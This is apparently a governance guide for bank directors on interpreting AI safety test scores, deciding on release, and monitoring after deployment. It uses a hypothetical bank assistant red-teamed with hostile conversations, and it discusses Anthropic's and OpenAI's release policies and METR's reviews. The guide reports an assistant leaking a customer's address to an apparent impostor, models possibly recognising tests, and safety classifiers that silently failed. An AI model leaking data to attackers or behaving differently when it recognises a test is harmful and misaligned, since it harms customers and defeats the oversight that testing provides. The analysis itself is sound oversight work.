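Many intelligence officials have resisted using numbers because they fear that a figure makes a guess look scientific and so encourages leaders to take risks. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this on national security officials, most of them American military officers. The officials read about a proposed operation, such as a hostage rescue, with its chances given either in words ("likely") or in numbers ("65 percent"). Among 199 officials, numbers lowered average support for the rescue from 5.33 to 4.52 on a seven-point scale and raised support for waiting for more information from 3.14 to 4.11. Among another 208 officials, numbers made almost no difference to overall support. Among 1,458 online workers, numbers again increased caution, and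 none of the groups became more reckless overall.

The critics had a stronger case about the people who produce the estimates. When Friedman and colleagues asked participants to judge how likely various statements were to be true, those who answered in numbers were more overconfident than those who answered in words, and the difference was greatest among the people with the worst judgement. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a later and larger study, found no real difference between words and numbers, but a great deal of overconfidence in both. In that study, 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO members and partners made 63,130 such judgements. The statements to which they gave a 90% chance of being true were true less than 60% of the time. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the overconfidence.

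These findings apply mainly to the bank's estimate of the share of customers who will attack the assistant, because that number is a judgement. Directors should expect a manager who is "90% sure" that the share is below 1% to be wrong more than one time in ten. The 0.3% was counted in a test, so the testers' temperament doesn't affect it much.

Managers can also choose words over numbers because words are easier to slant. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* reports that experts were more likely to use numbers when they wanted to convey the truth and words when they wanted to push their audience in one direction. If a board paper describes a risk as "well controlled", a director can reasonably ask for the figure and note how long management takes to provide it.

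One study offers modest support for presenting evidence in words rather than numbers. In *Information Representation, Scaling, and Experience in Inherent Risk Judgments*, 42 practising auditors and 55 auditing students assessed risk from evidence in one form or the other. The students agreed with one another more when the evidence was in words, but this does not show that their assessments were more accurate.

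### Directors and irrelevant good news

Jean-Lin Seow's experiments are unusual because they tested directors. *Cue usage in financial statement fraud risk assessments* (Seow, 2009) reports an experiment in which 107 people in Singapore, nearly all of them serving directors, read about a fictional company with six warning signs of accounting fraud, including executive bonuses that rose with profits and a dominant managing director. They rated the likelihood of fraud from 0 to 10, then read four more facts, for example that the company had a new external audit partner, as stock exchange rules required, and that it regularly gave to charity. Eight auditors and accounting academics had agreed beforehand that all four facts were irrelevant to fraud.

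The directors' average rating still fell from 5.50 to 3.64. Among the 119 accounting students who did the same exercise, the average fell from 6.80 to 4.57. Psychologists call this dilution, because the irrelevant facts weaken the effect of the relevant ones.

The experiment has weaknesses. Every participant saw the extra facts, so no comparison group rated the company twice without them, and some people may have lowered their rating because they assumed that new information was supposed to matter. Directors also had some reason to find a new audit partner reassuring. Only 8% of the listed-company directors whom Seow contacted by post took part. Still, the task is much closer to a risk committee's work than a guessing game about prices is, and board papers about AI systems often include similar facts, such as the supplier's certificates or the number of staff trained.

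About half the directors also had a checklist of warning signs. It did not help them find more of the real ones, and the most knowledgeable directors picked out slightly more irrelevant facts when they had it, although this result is statistically weak. The checklist did help students who knew little. *Dilution in director risk assessments* (Seow, 2014) also found that directors with more technical knowledge identified more of the relevant facts and were less susceptible to dilution, and that a checklist could not make up for a lack of knowledge. A board worried about AI would therefore probably gain more from one member who understands testing than from a standard list of questions.

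### Colours and risk matrices

Directors often see risks plotted on a risk matrix, or heat map, which is a grid of green, amber and red cells with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Professional bodies still promote these charts. AICPA & CIMA's *Heat maps enhance risk management and decision-making* (2025) recommends them for spotting risks that need immediate attention, and their CGMA site suggests using them to brief audit committees and boards.

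In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found little research testing whether risk matrices improve decisions, and showed mathematically that they can make decisions worse. Suppose a bank rates any probability above 50% as high and any from 10% to 50% as medium, and puts all losses between £100,000 and £1 million in one band. Within that band, it colours high-probability risks red and medium-probability risks amber. A 51% chance of losing £110,000 is then red, with an expected loss of about £56,000, while a 49% chance of losing £990,000 is amber, with an expected loss of about £485,000. A committee that deals with the red risk first is prioritising an expected loss about a ninth the size of the amber one.

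Cox showed that a risk matrix can do worse than random choice when the frequent risks are mild and the rare ones are severe. AI assistants fit this pattern because they are rude or unhelpful fairly often but disclose someone's account history very rarely.

Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel found further problems with risk matrices in the oil industry. According to a summary by the Society of Petroleum Engineers, they examined 30 technical papers that recommended the method and showed it in use. Many companies score risks by multiplying a likelihood rating by a severity rating. Some give the worst risks the highest ratings and some give them the lowest, and this choice can change which of two risks ranks as worse.

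For example, suppose the bank rates two of the assistant's failures on a scale where 5 is worst. Swearing at customers gets 5 for likelihood and 1 for severity, and disclosing an account history gets 2 and 4. The products are 5 and 8, so disclosure is the bigger problem. If the bank reverses the scale so that 1 is worst, swearing gets 1 and 5 and disclosure gets 4 and 2. The products are still 5 and 8, but the lower number is now worse, so swearing comes first even though the bank has learned nothing new about either failure.

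Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports that tiny changes in the boundaries between categories can also change the ranking. According to a summary in the industry magazine JPT, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, like Cox, knew of no published study in which matrices had improved decisions.

Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts Cox's list of faults but finds that matrices keep a workshop on track and direct managers' attention to the worst risks. That is a fair reason to start a discussion with a matrix, but not to settle it with one. Better design may also help a little. Cambridge University's Winton Centre drew a matrix whose cells grow larger as the risk increases, and the British government used that shape in its 2020 National Risk Register. The centre's *The Risk Matrix* reports that people who used the matrix answered 11 of 18 questions correctly, which the centre presents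 as a success even though they got seven wrong.

A single traffic light for a safety score is simpler than a matrix but shares some of its faults. Green covers both an assistant with no failures and one with three. A bank that wants to keep its colours could at least add grey for inconclusive results and print the number of failures in the coloured box.

### What happens to numbers inside organisations

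Experiments test people one at a time, but directors read numbers in meetings, among colleagues who have habits in how they use them. The accounting scholar Anette Mikes spent years studying such habits in banks. *From counting risk to making risk count* (2011) draws on detailed case studies of two banks and 53 interviews with risk staff at five others. In some banks, risk managers were devoted to measurement and kept trying to bring more kinds of risk into their models. Mikes calls this culture quantitative enthusiasm. In others, which had a culture of quantitative scepticism, risk managers trusted the models less. They gave senior executives scenarios of what might go wrong and their own opinions about new risks, and treated the numbers as prompts for discussion.

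People at an enthusiastic bank would see that 0.3% is below 0.5% and move to the next item, while people at a sceptical bank would ask what happened in the three conversations. Scepticism has drawbacks, though. It depends on risk managers whom executives will listen to, and it gives an executive who dislikes a bad score an excuse to dismiss it. Mikes observed and interviewed people rather than comparing results, so the study is good evidence that both cultures exist but much weaker evidence about which makes better decisions.

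Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, was harsher in *The Risk Management of Nothing* (2009), an essay written after the financial crisis. He objects to treating risk appetite as a fixed quantity that a company can write down and measure itself against. He sees it as the result of a continuing process in which people's values matter as much as their metrics. He also argues that risk management has followed the "logic of the audit trail", in which staff concentrate on producing records that somebody can check. The essay presents no data, but the Australian companies that stayed outside their stated risk appetite for two years or more fit its argument well. The bank could adopt an excellent clause about its assistant and file a green score every quarter without ever discussing whether its customers were safe.

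NASA managers' estimate of the space shuttle's risk is a well-known example of a number that was given more authority than it deserved. The shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates of the risk varied widely within NASA and its contractors. Working engineers put the chance of losing the shuttle on a given flight at roughly one in 100, while managers put it at one in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose one. Feynman noted that earlier rockets had failed about once in 25 flights. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

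The managers' figure of one in 100,000 seems to have started as an aspiration, and nobody had derived it from the engineers' figure. A 1985 NASA document argued that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether this meant that the probability *was* close to 1 or that it *ought* to be. The managers' figure then entered an official safety analysis, where it was easy to mistake for a finding.

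The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets advised against flying in such cold weather because the rubber seals in the boosters might fail. Their managers withdrew the advice after NASA officials challenged it. The commission found that the senior people who made the final decision did not know about the original recommendation. This case is slightly different from one in which a number grows more impressive each time someone repeats it, because there were both optimistic and pessimistic estimates, and only the optimistic one could easily reach senior decision-makers.

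### Misreading a safety score

Feynman also described a mistake that directors could easily make with a safety limit. On an earlier flight, hot gas had burned through a third of one seal's radius. Tests had shown that a seal would fail only if the damage reached the full radius, so NASA claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to burn at all. The damage showed that the engineers did not understand what was happening, so they could not be sure that the next burn would stop at a third.

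The bank's 0.3% is 40% below its limit, a margin of only three conversations, since six failures in the test would have sent the launch to the risk committee. If one of the three failures happened because the assistant believed a stranger who claimed to be a customer's wife, the bank has found a weakness but doesn't know how large it is. Directors should want an explanation of that failure whether the total was three or six. They should also be more suspicious of a pass if somebody changed the measurement shortly beforehand, as JPMorgan did before its 2012 trading losses.

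Directors can also rank products on small differences that may be due to chance. Suppose the bank tests assistants from three suppliers on 1,000 conversations each, and they fail two, three and four times. A bar chart would make the third look twice as bad as the first. Yet if all three had the same true failure rate of 0.3%, the best and worst results would still differ by at least two failures about 80% of the time. The bank should choose between them on price or service, or run a much larger test.

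Published scores are an even weaker basis for a ranking. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 100,000 reported results for 5,816 AI models. For 98.2% of the combinations of a model and a benchmark, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their figures differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. If a manager tells the board that one supplier's model beats another's by two points, the gap may only reflect differences in how the tests were run.

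Reuel and colleagues also interviewed about a dozen evaluators, engineers and policy staff, most of whom discussed how a single score hides the results for each part of a test. Some technical experts in *Next-Billion AI Index* (2026) similarly felt that a numerical rating of AI tools could not capture the nuances within each category, though as a group they found the index useful. Neither study involved directors, who have less technical knowledge and less time.

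Harms that nobody measured are the easiest to overlook, because a page of passing results doesn't show which tests were never run. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that benchmark scores can't show a chief information officer how a language model will change the way people work in their organisation. At the bank, call-centre staff might start copying the assistant's answers without checking them, or elderly customers might give up because they can't work out how to reach a person. Neither problem would change the 0.3%. The bank can't test for everything, but it can list the main things it hasn't tested on the same page as its results, in the same size of type.

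### Two summaries of the same test

Suppose that one of the assistant's three failures disclosed a customer's home address and the other two disclosed only which branch a customer used. A manager who is keen to launch could send the risk committee this page:

> The customer assistant is rated **green**. Its safety score is 99.70%, against a minimum of 99.50%. It had 25% fewer failures than the previous version and ranked first among the three versions tested. The expected number of harmful conversations is 6 a year, or 0.0003% of the total. There have been no customer privacy incidents to date. The supplier holds an international security certificate. Everyone on the project has completed training in responsible AI, and 91% of the staff who tried the assistant found it helpful.

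The manager could defend every line. The previous version failed four times and this one three times, which is 25% fewer. The version in first place may have been lucky. The forecast of six harmful conversations assumes that only one conversation in 1,000 is an attack and that no ordinary conversation goes wrong. There have been no privacy incidents because no customer has used the assistant yet. The last paragraph is the sort of good news that lowered the directors' ratings in Seow's experiment. Writing a failure rate of 0.3% as a score of 99.70% makes the result look like an excellent exam mark, and the limit, written the same way, would look almost as good.

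A more honest page takes longer to read but still fits on one side of paper:

> **Customer assistant: results of testing before launch**
>
> Our testers held 1,000 conversations in which they tried to make the assistant do something harmful. They succeeded in 3, and the limit is 5. In one of the three, the assistant gave a tester another customer's home address, and we do not yet know why. In the other two, it named a customer's branch. The true failure rate is probably between 1 and 9 in 1,000, so it could be above the limit. An assistant exactly at the limit would do this well in about one test in four. We expect 2 million conversations a year. Attacks could lead to anything from a few harmful conversations to several hundred, mainly because we do not know how many people will attack the assistant. We tested only in English and only with attackers who gave up after one conversation, and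 we have not measured how often ordinary conversations go wrong. The validation team, which does not report to the head of digital banking, read all three failures and 100 of the passes and agrees with the marking. It thinks the test was too small, but the head of digital banking disagrees. Under the bank's limits, the executive committee may approve the launch.

This page includes many numbers because if it described the risk as "low", one director might imagine a single harmful conversation a year and another a thousand. It gives counts instead of decimals, and it states that the range crosses the limit, since readers may not work that out. The leaked address comes before the statistics because no percentage would convey it. The page also includes the validators' disagreement, so the committee doesn't have to rely on managers to pass it on, as the people who launched Challenger did.

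No one has tested these two pages on directors, but it would be easy to do. Seow recruited some of the Singapore directors at training sessions, and the NATO study worked through military colleges. A course for directors could give one page to half the class and the other page to the rest, then ask everyone what they would want to know before the bank launched the assistant.

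## Choosing to release, restrict, delay or refuse

After reading an honest account of a test, directors must decide whether to release the system, release it with restrictions, delay it or refuse it. They need a rule for making that choice from the evidence, and companies use four main kinds, often in combination. The rules mostly lead to the same choice when a system is clearly safe or clearly dangerous. When the evidence is unclear, they can lead to different choices, which affects who bears the consequences of a mistake.

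### Four decision rules

Under a strict pass-or-fail rule, the bank would launch any assistant that failed 5 or fewer of 1,000 hostile conversations and reject any that failed 6 or more. Managers find such a rule hard to argue with. It works well when the test closely resembles the harm, the company can easily reverse a wrong decision, and most systems score far from the cutoff, since decisions about systems near the cutoff are often wrong.

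A safety margin makes the bank less likely to launch an assistant that exceeds its failure limit, but more likely to reject one that meets it. For example, the bank could keep its 0.5% limit but launch only assistants that fail at most once in 1,000 test conversations.

| True failure rate | Chance of launch with up to 5 failures allowed | Chance of launch with up to 1 failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
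| 0.1% | Over 99% | 74% |
| 0.3% | 92% | 20% |
| 0.5% | 62% | 4% |
| 0.8% | 19% | 0.3% |

The strict rule would let through about a fifth of assistants with a true failure rate of 0.8%, harming the customers whose details they leaked. With the margin, almost none would get through, but the bank would also reject four out of five assistants with a rate of 0.3%, which are good enough. The bank would lose the savings, and its customers would stay on hold. The margin is worth using if the harm it prevents is severe or permanent, but not if the harm is a rude answer.

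A team can get around either rule by repeating the test until the assistant passes. A margin is also easier to shrink than a limit, because nobody can show exactly how big it should be. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had a sixfold safety buffer to leave room for models to improve between rounds of tests. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine the precise buffer.

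Crossing a threshold can also require a step short of refusal, such as running more tests or adding safeguards. The bank's amber band works this way, since at 0.4% the head of digital banking has to explain each failure. Such triggers suit cases where extra evidence is easy to gather, or where a safeguard does little harm if it proves unnecessary. They work badly when the company can choose its own response, because a team can respond to a worrying result by running an easier test and doing nothing more.

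Under Anthropic's old policy, crossing a higher threshold would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that this gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed such a threshold. Other people bear the risk while a company delays that declaration.

The most flexible rule requires a written argument, based on all the evidence, that the system is safe enough. Anthropic moved toward this approach in October 2024, when it replaced tests specified in advance with an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from each threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger justified. A written argument can cover evidence that a score leaves out, such as signs that the model recognised the test, and harms that nobody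 yet knows how to measure.

But the people who write the argument also choose the evidence, and they often want to launch. Directors can check a sum more easily than they can notice what a long document omits. They are more likely to notice omissions if they ask the writers which result would have changed their conclusion, and have someone competent write the case against it. If they do neither and the argument is bad, the harm falls mostly on people outside the company, who may never see the argument.

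### Whether competitors' conduct should count

A written argument can also include what other companies are doing. A model's absolute risk is the risk it poses after safeguards, regardless of what other companies sell, while its marginal risk is only the risk it adds to what their models already pose.

Suppose the yearly chance of some catastrophe would be 1% without advanced AI, and models already on the market raise it to 3%. A new model is just as capable as those, but most people who might misuse it already have one of the existing models, so its release raises the chance only to 3.1%. Its marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points. If the same model were the only one on the market, it might add two percentage points.

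Anthropic argues for taking competitors into account because, if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections could set the pace and the careful one could lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real, but think a company that wouldn't pause alone should admit it instead of maintaining a promise to pause that it would break when the time came.

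Their objections are serious too. A company that paused would show credibly that it considered the danger real, and might push governments to act. Publishing a report that finds the risk unacceptably high will not get the same reaction if the company then releases the model anyway. Other developers may also use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. And even if each developer adds only a little risk, the total can be large.

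Marginal risk is also hard to check. A company has to judge what its rivals' models can do, including models they haven't released, and it benefits from overestimating them because its own model then seems to add less risk. The argument that a release adds little risk is most convincing when the capability is already available and nobody can withdraw it, and much weaker when it depends on what a rival might release next year.

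Competitors' conduct can make a policy stricter as well as looser. Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models, if necessary, when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or when all the competitors that have one also have stronger safeguards than its own. It admits it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds.

Arguments about marginal risk are less useful to a bank, because a rival's assistant leaking addresses doesn't reduce the harm to customers whose addresses the bank itself leaks.

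### OpenAI's delayed open model

OpenAI faced the question of marginal risk in 2025, when it was preparing its first open-weight language model since 2019. In July, days before the planned launch, Altman postponed it without setting a new date. He said that the company needed more time to run safety tests and review high-risk areas, and that it couldn't take the weights back after publishing them.

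OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August. Because anyone with the weights could retrain it for harmful purposes, the company's researchers trained a copy of the larger version before the release to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The copy still fell short of the "High" capability threshold in OpenAI's framework. The researchers also compared it with other developers' open models and found that it would add little to the biological capabilities already available.

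The absolute result mattered more, and the marginal result supported it. If the copy had crossed the threshold, OpenAI would have had to decide whether the existence of similar models justified publishing another. The delay lasted about three weeks, which is a reasonable wait for testing something a company can't withdraw.

### A threshold Anthropic could not rule out

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 without knowing whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had been able to rule this out for all its earlier models. Because it could not do so for Opus 4, it applied the safeguards it required for models with that capability, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These included classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen conversations, to block a narrow range of help with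 weapons, and stronger security for the model's weights.

The rule reversed the usual burden of proof for a trigger. Anthropic had to show that the model was far enough from the threshold, and failing to show this had the same effect as crossing the threshold. An inconclusive test therefore led to more protection. Under an ordinary trigger, the same result might have led to no added protection, which would have rewarded the company for imprecise testing.

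The precaution also had fairly small drawbacks. The filters were bound to block some legitimate questions from biologists, and Anthropic had to pay for the computing power to run them, but most customers could use the model normally. The decision would have been much harder if the only safeguard had been to withhold the model.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply. The standard already didn't require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that someone seeking a weapon was more likely to bypass the model's safeguards with prompts than to steal its weights. This is plausible, but a company that relaxes a standard just before it has to meet it can expect outsiders to wonder whether it could have met the old one.

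A decision that relies on safeguards also depends on someone noticing when they fail. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had previously missed, according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). As a result, the company revised its assessment of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though the rating went no higher than "low".

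### When AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic has found it much harder to apply its threshold for automated AI research. The threshold reflects a concern that each generation of models could help build the next one faster, so that other dangers arrive before anyone is ready for them.

Under the July 2026 policy, Anthropic can meet this threshold in either of two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, for which Anthropic sets three conditions:

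- It must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate. It compares the pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest progress it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
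- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of progress into one. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods that use it three times as efficiently, the total gain is ninefold. A year at double the rate would then bring an 81-fold gain, not an 18-fold one, because the gains from each year multiply. Doubling researchers' productivity may speed up progress by much less.

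Anthropic revised this threshold three times in 2026. In February it merged two older thresholds into one, according to Williams and Freund. A model would have reached the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic had promised to write an affirmative case for safety if that happened, but it no longer makes that promise. In July the company added that a steady or slowing pace of progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

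### The August report and METR's reviews

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the company's models as they stood on 15 July. It rated the risk from automated research as low. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic was less sure. Its central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

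METR read both versions and used figures in the private one to calculate an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

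Anthropic's public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But readers would naturally take "not yet" to mean that some gap remained, and nobody can measure the pace of AI research well enough to tell 1.97 from 2.03. This was the second report to draw such criticism, after METR (2026) found in May that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk.

METR made its own estimate as well. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic invited METR in, and that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Over about eleven weeks its staff studied internal data and interviewed employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

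| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Pace since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025, on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same comparison under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same comparison using models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Share of the acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80%, a guess |

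A strict rule would not work here. The interval extends well above and below two, and the choice of analysis affects the result even more than sampling error does. METR's starting period also isn't quite the baseline that Anthropic's policy describes, so even an exact figure would not have settled the question.

Outsiders can't do much better, because they lack the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement) adds that the acceleration is much harder to see from released models alone. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment,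 concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

### A threshold met by expectation

Zinner compares the documents for Anthropic's stock-market listing, in which the company changed its position in stages before and after METR published its findings. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ..." rather than on what it had observed from current models.

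A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card statement concerns a single model, while the later one concerns the pace of improvement across several.

There is a good reason to let expectations count, because benchmark scores measure existing models and a company that waited for the observed rate to double would find out months late. But a forecast is much harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic has not said in the filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. Anthropic used its forecast to declare a threshold met, but another company could use the same freedom to keep forecasting that it would stay just below the threshold.

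The policy does not require Anthropic to stop when it meets the threshold. Instead, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, including threats from its own staff and models. It also plans ambitious security research, regular tests of its models' values and behaviour, and an internal team that is better at defeating its safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this last goal on 6 October, five weeks before the announcement.

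The policy's recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter. They call for a strong argument that nobody with inside access, including the chief executive, could get significant help from the models in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard if other developers don't.

It is unclear whether Anthropic's rule requiring outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports now applies. Anthropic reached its decision by looking at future models, so it could argue that no present model has crossed the threshold and that the rule does not yet apply. It said in the November filing that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications". Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the public would have had to read a securities filing to learn of the decision.

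Anthropic restricted deployment on 30 November by pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to an essay by Amodei reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its published policy didn't clearly require this. The policy requires a delay only if Anthropic is well ahead of its competitors or behind them on safeguards, although Anthropic reserves the right to pause in other cases. Pausing general release doesn't by itself stop a company from using its newest models internally, which is how AI speeds up AI research.

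In May 2025 Anthropic responded to an uncertain result by switching on safeguards it had already prepared. For automated research it had mostly goals rather than ready safeguards, and it responded to uncertainty with further assessment. A board that approves a trigger should therefore ask whether the response it calls for already exists.

### Exceptions at approval

A committee can record an exception to go ahead with one system while keeping the limit in place for all others. The record should name the requirement the system missed, the reason for proceeding, any extra restrictions and the date the permission ends. The person who asks for the exception should not be the one who grants it.

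Exceptions tend to grow, as Williams and Freund show by tracing one through Anthropic's policy. In 2023 the company allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version allowed this if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. By February 2026 competitors' conduct had become the main reason for dropping the promise to pause. Anthropic made the changes openly, and may have been right to make them. A bank can watch for the same drift by counting its exceptions. If a committee has waived the same limit five times in a year, it should change the limit or start enforcing it.

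A company can often avoid an exception by changing the system or how people use it. JPMorgan Chase restricted its employees' use of ChatGPT in February 2023, reportedly as part of its usual controls on outside software. In 2024 it gave tens of thousands of employees its own portal to OpenAI's models, set up so that OpenAI would not train on the bank's data. The bank's publicly stated concern was control of its data, which a restriction addressed but no safety score would have.

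### The decision on the bank assistant

The customer assistant scored 0.3% against a limit of 0.5%, which would normally let the executive committee launch it. But in one test conversation it disclosed another customer's home address, and the board's clause lets it read only the records of the customer it is talking to. Either the permissions failed or the assistant accepted an impostor as that other customer, and the bank doesn't know which. Because the bank can't rule out a breach of the clause, the chief risk officer treats the disclosure as a breach and refers the decision to the board's risk committee, which alone can grant an exception.

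The committee could grant one and release the assistant to everybody. If 1% of the 2 million conversations a year are hostile and one in 1,000 of those reveals an address, the assistant will reveal about 20 addresses a year. Because the test found only one such case, the true figure could be below one or above 100. Customers would suffer nearly all the harm from a mistake, and the bank could not make an address secret again.

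Delay would give the engineers time to explain the leak and the testers time to run several thousand more conversations. That would help, but no test inside the bank can resolve the biggest uncertainty, which is how many real customers will attack the assistant. Refusal would make sense if the assistant offered little benefit or if nobody could fix the fault, but the bank has no evidence of either.

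The committee chooses a limited release. For three months, 5% of the app's customers will get a version that answers general questions and has no access to customer records. All three test failures revealed information from those records, so this version should be unable to repeat them. The board's clause also requires a separate test because this is a new version.

Three months should produce roughly 25,000 conversations. Staff can read a random sample to replace the committee's guess about the hostile share with an estimate. If none of the 25,000 ends in harm, the rate of harm is probably below about one in 8,000, assuming the grader misses nothing. That rate would still allow up to 240 harmful conversations in a year of full use, so even a trial with no detected harm would not justify an automatic move to full release.

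The minute might read:

> **Board risk committee, 9 June 2027: customer assistant**
>
> The committee declined to grant an exception for a full launch. It approved a version without access to customer records, for 5% of app customers, from 1 July to 30 September 2027. In 1,000 hostile conversations, the tested version failed 3 times, against a limit of 5. The true rate is probably between 1 and 9 in 1,000. One failure disclosed a home address and two disclosed a customer's branch. Members read all three conversations. We do not know why the assistant disclosed the address, how many customers will attack it, or how often ordinary conversations go wrong. We tested only in English, and the assistant may have recognised some of the tests. The launch will go ahead only if, before 1 July, the restricted version completes 1,000 new hostile conversations with no more than 5 failures and the validation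 team confirms that it cannot reach customer records. The head of digital banking argued for a full launch, because the score was within the limit and customers are waiting too long on the telephone. The head of validation supported the limited release but considers 1,000 conversations too few. Ms Okafor voted against because she wanted to wait for an explanation of the leak, since the same fault could affect other systems that use the customer database. The committee will not consider access to customer records until the engineers have explained the leak and the assistant has resisted 3,000 attempts to obtain another customer's details. The head of digital banking will switch the assistant off on 30 September 2027 unless the committee has renewed its permission by then.

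Ms Okafor's objection is the most useful line in the minute because it gives the engineers something to check this week. Under the last paragraph, whoever wants the assistant to continue has to make the case for it. Without that requirement, the trial would probably continue past September because nobody had put it on an agenda.

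## Watching the limit after deployment

The bank's assistant will go offline on 30 September 2027 unless the risk committee renews its permission. Suppose the trial goes well, the engineers explain the leaked address and fix the fault, and in January 2028 the committee lets the assistant read customer records and serve everyone who uses the app. The scores behind that decision immediately start to go out of date, because customers ask new questions, attackers learn what works and the supplier changes the model. Ongoing monitoring is one part of validation, but for a limit to work, someone must also see the figures in time and be able to switch the assistant off.

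### What to measure, and who should see it

| Measure | What it can reveal | Who sees it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations, as a share of those checked | Ordinary performance getting worse | Product team daily, chief risk officer monthly, risk committee quarterly |
| Severe incidents, listed one by one | Harm that a percentage would hide | Chief risk officer within one working day, chair of the risk committee within a week |
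| Complaints | Problems nobody thought to test for | Product team weekly, chief risk officer monthly |
| Human overrides, when staff correct the assistant or take over from it | Mistakes the grader misses, or staff who have stopped checking | Product team weekly, chief risk officer monthly |
| Near misses, when a safeguard stops a failure | Growing reliance on the last safeguard | Product team and chief risk officer weekly |
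| Changes by the supplier | Whether the bank still runs the system it approved | Chief risk officer on the day the bank learns of them |
| Hours when monitoring was off | Harm that nobody could have seen | Chief risk officer the same day |

Complaints undercount the worst harm. If the assistant gives a customer's address to a stranger, the stranger has no reason to complain, and the customer, who took no part in the conversation, may never find out.

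The override rate can mislead when it falls as well as when it rises. If the bank's staff overrule 8% of the fraud detector's alerts in January and 1% in June, the detector may have improved, or the staff may have stopped reading the alerts. The bank can find out by slipping in 50 alerts it knows to be wrong and counting how many the staff reject.

The last row is easy to forget. Anthropic missed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, and a low incident count means very little during a gap like that. To catch such a gap, the bank can send a fake leak through the live system every morning and check that the alarm goes off.

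### Setting amber early enough

An amber level is useful only if it leaves enough time to act before the indicator turns red. Suppose the assistant normally tries about 10 times a week to open records it has no permission to see. The access controls block every attempt, and the committee has set red at 40 attempts a week. If attempts are doubling at a steady pace, the bank can work backwards from red:

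amber = red ÷ 2^(response time ÷ doubling time)

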